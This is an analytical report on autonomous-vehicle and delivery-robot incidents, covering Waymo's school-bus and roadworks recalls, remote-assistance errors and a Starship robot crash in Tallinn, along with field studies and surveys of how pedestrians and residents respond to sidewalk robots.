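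Waymo paused its service during the power cut, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Afterwards it began giving cars information about regional power cuts so they could pass dark traffic lights more decisively. That should reduce the number of requests, but it also removes some of the human checks that Waymo once thought necessary. In its post, Waymo mentions better emergency plans but no increase in the number of agents.

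### A year of passing school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped and then drove on too soon. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes one case, in Atlanta on 22 September. The car came out of a side street, stopped, steered round the front of the bus near children getting off, and drove past the stop arm.

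#### A change in prediction

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The software already had a rule against getting in the way of buses. With the new predictions, it could treat a car waiting for a school bus as holding the bus up, and drive the car on to clear the way.

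A small change to an agent model altered the car's behaviour in a situation the engineers may not have considered. The sensors worked, and the rule about not blocking buses was sensible, but the software gave that rule priority over the requirement to stay stopped. Measuring average displacement error would probably not have exposed the fault, because it appeared only when a forecast triggered the wrong rule.

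Waymo identified the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Koopman asked whether the school-bus problem was old or new, and argued that either answer would be troubling. If it was old, Waymo had missed it or left it unfixed. If it was new, the company's earlier safe miles had been driven by different software and did not predict how the new version would behave. The recall report supports the second answer. This weakens any claim that past mileage proves a new release safe in a particular situation. It casts less doubt on Waymo's overall injury figures, because a release can get worse at one rare task without causing more injuries in total.

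#### The agent who answered "No"

The problem continued after the update. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. At about 7.55 am, a school bus stopped to pick up children on a road with two lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

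This looks like a different fault from the one in the recall. The car stopped correctly, detected its uncertainty, and sent the right question to an agent, who gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet explained why. The agent may have had a poor view of the situation, too little time, or a habit of approving requests, and each would need a different remedy.

Six vehicles passed the bus during that stop, and the NTSB identifies only the Waymo car as automated. Four of the others passed before the Waymo car moved. Human drivers often break this law, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often before it decided on the December recall. Koopman nevertheless estimates that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure, so it is a reason for concern but not a precise measurement.

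He also reports that only about 2 per cent of human drivers caught by Austin's cameras are caught again. A driver who is fined learns from it, but Waymo's cars all share the same software and will repeat a mistake until engineers fix it. The school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were running, and Waymo refused.

#### The query into the fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had found happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA will use the query to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, so opening it is not a finding against the company.

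Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix, which shows that the problem continued but not that the fix was useless. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before 17 November 2025, while there were roughly 40 weeks of school between that date and the query. If there were 20 incidents before the fix and 21 after it, most would have come afterwards even though the weekly rate had fallen by about three-quarters. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total is not public, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual change in the rate.

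According to Bot Mutiny, Waymo replied that its cars have received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but some incidents don't lead to citations. According to Waymo's own recall report, the company's monitoring found the first known case, which the police did not cite.

### Closed lanes and police signals

Waymo also issued a recall over a fault in how its cars handled motorway roadworks, and the problem recurred. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases of cars entering closed areas, on three days. In Phoenix, cars drove past signs closing a slip road once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between traffic cones into lanes where work was under way.

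Cars that run the same software and encounter the same cones can all make the same odd mistake on the same day, which seven human drivers would be unlikely to do. A test that treats each car as an independent trial will therefore underestimate how many cars can fail in one day.

Waymo said its cars had entered the roadworks either because the software had not recognised them or because it had prioritised avoiding another hazard over staying out of them. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, in which one reasonable rule also overrode a more important one. The company paused motorway driving, updated the software in June and began to return to motorways on 25 June. Among other changes, the update made cars slow down when they might be in roadworks and let remote agents do more to help them.

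On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which police cars hold back the traffic behind them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

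The car on Interstate 280 needed to understand that the patrol car's movements were an order, as well as predict its position. Without that understanding, a slow vehicle moving across the lanes may look like something to overtake. Waymo's June update had improved how its cars responded to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in roadworks, so the improvement would not have applied if this car saw none.

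California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways on 11 November. The cars had repeatedly entered areas where people were working, which the department called an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the roadworks incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, but it also suspended motorway trips in its other markets. The ban will last until the company proves it has corrected the problem.

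Waymo then announced two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of cars at 4,488 and says some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the company was still working on a fix for the closed-lane fault, while an update for the other was reportedly already in place.

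### A pavement robot and a bus

A pavement robot can cause injuries by making others react, even if it is too light and slow to do much damage by hitting something. At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a robot that Starship operates for the delivery company Bolt entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A bus driver braked hard, and standing passengers fell. The bus also hit the robot. Up to nine people were hurt, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026).

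The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* reports that Starship blamed the robot's failure to read a signal on the lighting after dark, an illuminated advertisement, and the way the pedestrian and vehicle lights lined up. Starship's robots are supposed to wait on the kerb if they cannot tell whether the road is clear. That safeguard works only when the robot detects its own uncertainty, and a robot that mistakes another light for its own green signal may not detect any.

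Detecting the approaching bus should have been a second safeguard. The transport company says that its driver and other road users noticed the robot coming, but no published account explains whether the robot detected the bus or what its software predicted the bus would do. If the software relied on the bus stopping, its prediction was correct, but people were still injured. Models of cooperation usually treat a collision as the bad outcome and braking as a minor burden on the other party. When a bus is full of standing passengers, braking can do more harm than hitting the robot.

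The two companies disagree about what happened next. The transport company says the robot left before the police arrived, which may be an offence. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one official as saying, "The robot fled, if you can put it that way." Starship says its data show that the robot moved to a safe place beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. Both accounts could be true. Clearing the road is good engineering, but it may not satisfy a law that requires those involved to remain. The police have yet to establish the facts, and Starship has routed its robots away from the junction.

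Wilkins also mentions an Arizona lawsuit in which a 73-year-old woman alleges that a Starship robot knocked her down and then repeatedly drove into her as she tried to get up. No court has decided whether this happened. If it did, the robot shared the Cruise car's most serious fault, which was to keep moving after hitting someone.

### A mobility scooter and a robot that yielded badly

In 2025, a man using a mobility scooter in West Hollywood, California, filmed a Serve robot that got in his way on the pavement. Serve blamed the system that predicts how people will move and decides how to yield to them. The only evidence is his video and the company's explanation, which is much less than the NTSB gathers.

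Yielding to a scooter is harder than yielding to someone on foot. Suppose a robot 60 centimetres wide stops in the middle of a pavement 1.5 metres wide. A pedestrian can turn sideways and squeeze through the 45 centimetres left on either side, but a scooter 65 centimetres wide cannot pass. If the robot stops against one edge instead, it leaves 90 centimetres and the scooter can get by. A planner that counts any stop as yielding will not distinguish between the two positions.

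A scooter may also travel faster than a pedestrian and needs room to turn, and its rider cannot step off the kerb to make way. A model trained mostly on people walking may therefore predict that the rider will avoid the robot in ways that are physically impossible.

### What failed in each case

| Case | Main failure | What the machine did | Harm | Basis of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Recognition and prediction | Drove on until too late | One death | Final NTSB report |
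| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Knowing its own state | Pulled over with a woman underneath | Serious injuries | Report commissioned by Cruise |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Prediction, then choice of rule | Stopped, then drove on | None reported | Waymo's recall report |
| San Francisco power cut, 2025 | Getting help | Waited in traffic | Congestion | Waymo's account |
| Austin, January 2026 | Getting help | Stopped, then followed a wrong answer | None | Preliminary NTSB facts |
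| Santa Monica, January 2026 | Possibly too little caution | Braked but hit a child | Minor injuries | Preliminary NTSB facts |
| Motorway closures, 2026 | Recognition and choice of rule | Entered closed lanes | None reported | Recall report for April and May; state regulator for November |
| Tallinn, October 2026 | Recognition of a signal | Crossed on red | Up to nine injured | Disputed; police inquiry open |
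| Serve, West Hollywood, 2025 | Prediction and yielding | Blocked a scooter | Obstruction | Video and Serve's explanation |

The table cannot show which kind of failure is most common. Waymo appears in five of the nine rows partly because it has far more driverless cars on American roads than its rivals, and partly because American regulators publish their inquiries. Some cities also detect more incidents than others. Koopman notes that many of the school-bus reports came from Austin because its buses carry cameras, whereas Atlanta relied on people who happened to be watching. A city without cameras on its buses could have had as many incidents and reported none.

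A single case can still suggest that others exist. NHTSA had one media report when it opened its first school-bus inquiry. It reasoned that similar incidents were likely because Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, and it was right. But investigators cannot tell from this kind of reasoning whether there were ten incidents or a hundred without the company's logs.

### When stopping is the wrong response

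Engineers often treat stopping as the safe choice, and it was in several of these cases, but not all. The Waymo car in Santa Monica stopped at once after hitting the girl, the cars near school buses should have stayed where they were, and the Cruise car did harm by moving again after it had stopped. During the power cut, however, stationary cars blocked streets that emergency vehicles needed. A robot that stopped suddenly in front of a bus would also be in danger itself and might cause another crash.

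The right choice depends on who is near the machine and what it is blocking. Suppose p is the probability that a person is underneath the car after an impact. Driving to the kerb has an expected harm of 10,000 × p, and staying has an expected harm of 20 because the car blocks a lane. With these invented numbers, the car should stay whenever p is above 0.002. Cruise's software classed the crash as a side impact, which in effect treated p as zero. For a Waymo car at a dark traffic light, p really was close to zero and blocking the road was unusually harmful, so moving was better.

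A fixed rule, such as always pulling over or always stopping in the lane, will therefore fail in some cases. The software needs to estimate p, and it should not let that estimate fall to zero just because the sensors no longer detect a person. The car also needs somewhere to go, which it may not have in the middle of a traffic jam.

### When the human answer is the error

Human judgement failed in three of these or closely related incidents. Uber's safety driver was not watching the road, and the agent in Michigan misidentified the bus. In another Tallinn crash, a remote driver stopped a taxi at a red light, then drove it into the junction, where it collided with a vehicle in a bus lane. IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* reports that the taxi company blamed human error and said its systems had worked normally. The taxi also had a safety driver on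 board, as Estonian regulators require, but this did not prevent the crash.

A car can reduce this risk by treating an agent's answer as evidence instead of as the final decision. Suppose the car thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a bus has its signals on, and agents answer such questions correctly 98 per cent of the time. After the agent replies "No", Bayes' rule gives

P(signals on | "No") = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

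If passing a bus with active signals carries a penalty of 1,000 and waiting carries a penalty of 30, driving on has an expected penalty of about 160, so the car should keep waiting. If the car had initially assigned only a 50 per cent probability to the signals being on, the same answer would lower that to 2 per cent, and the car should go. The NTSB has not published the probability that the car in Austin assigned, so the car's software may have been right to accept the answer, given the information it had.

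The car could also ask a second agent. In the 90 per cent example, another "No" would reduce the chance that the signals were on to about 0.4 per cent, provided that the two agents make independent mistakes. If both are looking at the same blurred picture, the second opinion helps much less. Second opinions also add to the agents' work, and asking for one about every dark traffic light would have made San Francisco's backlog worse. A company would therefore have to reserve them for answers that would let the car do something dangerous.

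## Observation and surveys of bystanders

Researchers have studied ordinary encounters with delivery robots by following the robots along pavements, filming them and collecting videos that passers-by posted online. Accident investigations miss these encounters because they start when a robot injures someone or blocks a road, whereas most people walk round the robot and nobody files a report. The people observed had not volunteered, and most were busy with something else.

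### Making way

For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023) filmed Starship robots for about 12 hours in the English towns of Milton Keynes and Northampton, and also observed them during a week in Tallinn. Most people barely looked at the robots, but many adjusted to them. Two people walking side by side moved into single file and squeezed past a lamp post. A window cleaner stopped work to let a robot through, then nudged it with a foot when it slowed down. A restaurant worker putting traffic cones round an open basement door pulled a trolley out of a robot's way and waited until the robot had gone before putting down a cone.

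Pelikan and colleagues conclude that people on the street effectively let robots pass, so a successful delivery is partly their work. They add that making way for a robot does not mean accepting it. They chose clips to illustrate kinds of behaviour and did not count encounters, so their study shows how people adjust but not how often. Marohn recorded 25 encounters in West Hollywood, noting whether pedestrians veered, stopped or changed speed, but considers the sample too small to confirm any trend.

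Some adjustments were sudden. In one of the English videos, a robot braked with nothing visible in its way, and a pedestrian walking behind it almost tripped over it. A planner that predicts the movements only of people ahead of the robot would classify that stop as safe.

People in Seoul still gave way after robots had operated there for more than a year, so novelty may not fully explain this politeness. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week walking alongside robots at each of two sites, one in a crowded central district and one on the outskirts. The robots rarely moved aside for anyone. When a person was in the way, the robots sounded a car horn or played a recorded request to pass. Cheon and Shin call these findings partial because their paper mainly describes a research method.

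In the Michigan and Toulouse laboratories, the robot did more of the avoiding than people did. The street observers did not measure how much each side did, but a robot that stops on a narrow pavement and sounds its horn leaves people little choice but to move aside. A predictor trained on recordings from such streets would learn that people move aside, and a planner that relied on it would keep making them do so.

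### Freeing stuck robots

In *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users*, Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues (2024) analysed 117 TikTok videos and 2,067 comments on them. Robots could not continue by themselves in 14 cases and got help in 13. Seven people pushed a robot, and six others pressed crossing buttons or moved obstacles. The seven who pushed were probably in separate videos, although Rojas describes them as all pushing the same robot.

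The rate of help in these videos, 13 out of 14, is almost certainly higher than usual. Yu and colleagues searched for videos of delivery robots using the words "lost" and "why", which favours robots in trouble. People may also be more likely to post a video of a robot being helped than one of a robot that nobody helps. All seven people who pushed a robot were either filming or knew somebody was filming them.

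Direct observation gives a more mixed picture. *Sharing the Sidewalk* (2023) describes a 2021 trial of small Kiwibot robots in Pittsburgh. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University watched for 25 hours over 16 visits and interviewed eight passers-by. They saw a woman lift a robot out of a gap, pat it and walk on, and a construction worker raise a hose so that a robot could pass underneath. Other people walked past stuck robots or photographed them. Late in the trial, the robots began sounding a siren and displaying "HELP ME" when they were stuck, and passers-by seemed more willing to help.

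*Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025) reports a field study on and near a university campus, in which researchers secretly controlled robots that appeared to be unsure what to do. In 15.5 hours, 29 passers-by stepped in to help. The figures for two of the locations allow a rough comparison:

| Location | Hours | People passing per minute | Helpers | Helpers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement outside a faculty building | 6.5 | 7.3 | 14 | 2.2 |
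| Main pedestrian path | 5.5 | 28.2 | 10 | 1.8 |

The main path had nearly four times as many people but no more helpers per hour. About one passer-by in 200 helped at the quieter location and one in 930 on the main path. The robots may not have needed help all the time, in which case these shares understate how willing people were. Even so, a company should not assume that a stuck robot will get help sooner on a busier street.

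### Help that nobody logs

Companies usually count interventions by their own staff. The fall in interventions reported by Woowa Brothers, for example, covers only remote ones. If a passer-by lifts a robot's wheel out of a gap and the robot drives on, the company may record the whole trip as autonomous. If remote staff helped robots 50 times and passers-by helped them 30 times, the company would report 50 interventions, although the robots needed help 80 times. Its engineers could find some of the missing cases by checking the logs for robots that were stuck and then moved without using their motors.

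The time people lose by making way is harder to record. If a robot passes 200 people a day and each loses two seconds, the total is nearly seven minutes. For a fleet of 20, the total is more than two hours a day, but each person loses so little that hardly anyone would complain.

Pittsburgh residents placed only nine orders during the trial, so the public got very little in return for accommodating the robots. Kiwibot generated about 1,400 simulated deliveries to create more encounters. People who stepped aside for a robot or freed a stuck one could not tell that it was probably empty.

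Many people do not seem to mind the robots or helping them. Cheon and Shin found that people who spent their working day on the street, such as delivery riders, were largely unbothered by the robots. In Yu and colleagues' videos, seven helpers laughed or sounded pleased after helping. But *Sharing the Sidewalk* cites research in Estonia in which some social media users objected that people who freed robots from snow were working for delivery companies without pay. An occasional favour is a small matter, but a company that relies on favours to keep its staffing low is passing part of its costs on to the public.

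Paid help can also be hard to see. In central Seoul, a company employee monitored the robots from a distance. Cheon and Shin saw an operator slip into a shop when a customer came to collect an order, so the robot would have appeared to arrive alone.

### People who cannot simply step aside

The two-second estimate is fair only for people who can sidestep a robot. In one of Yu and colleagues' videos, an elderly woman on a mobility scooter had to stop and find a way round a robot, while a man stepped into the road. Carnegie Mellon University (2024), reporting on discussions between disabled people and roboticists, explains that a robot can block the only safe path for people with mobility disabilities.

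A wheelchair user in Pittsburgh was much more positive. The researchers asked her to rate the robots from 1 ("dangerous") to 5 ("very safe"), and she chose 5 because they stopped and waited until she had moved. She had met one on a pedestrian crossing, where there may have been room to pass. On a narrow pavement, a robot that stops can block the way, as in the Serve scooter incident. During an earlier trial in Pittsburgh, a robot blocked a kerb ramp. An agent model for wheelchair users therefore has to include the width and turning space they need and the places where they can get on and off the pavement, so that the planner can keep the robot from waiting on a ramp.

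The model needs a different change for blind pedestrians. A blind person may face a robot and keep walking without knowing it is there. A robot that recognises a white cane or a guide dog should treat the person as unaware of it until they react to a sound or a touch. From the recorded request in Seoul, a blind person would learn that a robot was trying to pass, but not on which side. Starship's *Accessibility and Robot Delivery* (2026) acknowledges that people ask how a cane user will know a robot is there and how a guide dog will react.

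Blind people may also get less benefit from the service. Starship's app crashed when Girma (2020), a deafblind disability rights lawyer, tried it with the iPhone's screen reader. Starship may have fixed this since, but at the time she couldn't order from the robots she could meet on the pavement.

Children may be interested in the robot itself. In Pittsburgh, a robot stopped in front of a mother and four children, who gathered round it. The smallest asked why it had stopped, and the mother needed more than a minute to get them moving again. A goal-inference model that lists only doors and street corners as destinations cannot explain this, because the child's destination is the robot. The robot can prolong the encounter by waiting for the path to clear, and might end it sooner by backing away slowly.

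Dogs make their owners' movements harder to predict. One woman in Pittsburgh stepped into the street to keep her two barking dogs away from a robot, and a cyclist had to swerve round her. A model needs to treat a dog and its owner as two agents joined by a lead, because the dog's fear or excitement can change where the owner walks. The robot should also keep further away from the pair than it would from the owner alone.

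These are single scenes, so they show which situations a robot must be able to handle but not how often they will arise. The Pittsburgh researchers rarely saw disabled people near the robots, and observation alone cannot show whether some were avoiding those streets.

### Testing, blocking and kicking

The crossing game predicts that people will exploit a machine that always yields. Yu and colleagues saw six people step in front of a robot on purpose to test it, including one who pretended to tie a shoelace. At least four of the six were filming or knew about the camera. In the videos, people changed course or stopped to make way 28 times, and nobody interfered with a robot that was already stuck.

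The people who blocked robots seem to have been curious or playing, not trying to save time. On a pavement there is little time to save, because a robot that stops is still in the way. The prediction applies better at junctions, where robots often wait until no vehicles are coming and drivers could carry on. But in one video, three out of five drivers lost time by politely stopping for a waiting robot that showed no sign of crossing.

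These studies therefore provide little evidence that people routinely exploit cautious pavement robots. The Seoul robots are an imperfect test of this, because they asked people to move. The findings also may not apply to driverless cars, because a pedestrian can save several seconds by stepping out in front of one.

People treat robots in ways they would not treat strangers. In Seoul, they fiddled with the antennas of parked robots and opened the food compartments. Some people are hostile. The Pittsburgh trial recorded seven people kicking a robot, three turning one over or throwing it into a skip, and three acts of vandalism. That is about one deliberate act for every 108 deliveries, counting simulated deliveries. In 2026, someone in Philadelphia kicked over a delivery robot 18 days after the service began there (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Kicking a robot does not help anyone cross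 a road sooner, so programming robots to yield less would probably not prevent it.

### What people say when asked

Public opinion seems to vary widely with who answers and what the question is. Of the 173 TikTok comments that expressed a view on having delivery robots around, 119 were favourable, and of the 207 on whether people should help robots in difficulty, 204 were supportive. Many of these commenters may never have shared a pavement with a robot, and a short video of a robot in difficulty encourages sympathy.

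In a survey of residents of Chicago's 1st Ward, 83.7 per cent of respondents strongly disagreed with expanding robot deliveries further in the ward, according to the local alderman's newsletter, *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* (La Spata, 2026). Block Club Chicago's *Why Many Chicagoans Are Saying No To More Delivery Robots* reports almost 500 replies and describes the question as whether the robots should be allowed to operate across the ward.

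The result shows that about 400 residents felt strongly, which is good reason for an alderman to take notice, but it does not show what most residents think. A Chicago ward has roughly 55,000 people, so fewer than one in 100 replied, and people with a complaint had more reason to reply. Someone who opposes expansion also may not want a ban. La Spata refused to let the two companies, Coco and Serve, expand, but he did not ask Coco to leave the small area where it already operated. Popular Science still describes his decision as a temporary ban on both companies. It also reports that more than 3,600 people signed a petition for a citywide ban.

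Some of the opposition followed visible failures. In March 2026, two robots crashed into bus shelters within a week. A man whose security camera recorded one crash told Government Technology that the robots "don't really bother me", although he thought they had problems to fix. In September, several Coco robots blocked a pavement when they all changed route at once. Coco blamed a deployment error and said it had cleared the robots within minutes, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026).

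The time of day can also change people's answers, and therefore a study's conclusions. In Seoul, office workers on their way to lunch called the robots a nuisance, while those coming back found them endearing and sometimes patted them. Responses also change over months as the novelty wears off. Hardly anyone in Seoul's central district stopped to look at the robots, whereas people in Pittsburgh were often seeing one for the first time.

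When the City of Chicago (2022) proposed the trial, it wanted to know whether robots could safely replace vehicle trips without inconveniencing other people on the pavement. Supporters reasonably point out that if a robot does not deliver a meal, a car may, as the Chicago Sun-Times (2026) reports. To judge the trade-off, the city would need to know how many car trips the robots replace and how much trouble they cause pedestrians.

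The companies' permits require them to report injuries, according to CBS News Chicago, but those reports will not include a wheelchair user who was unhurt but had to turn back. Chicago's 311 service line also now has a category for robot complaints, which covers lesser problems, but only those that somebody reports. A survey of randomly chosen residents along the robots' routes could fill the gap by asking how often in the past week a robot had made them stop, turn back or step into the road. It could include enough disabled respondents to report their answers separately.
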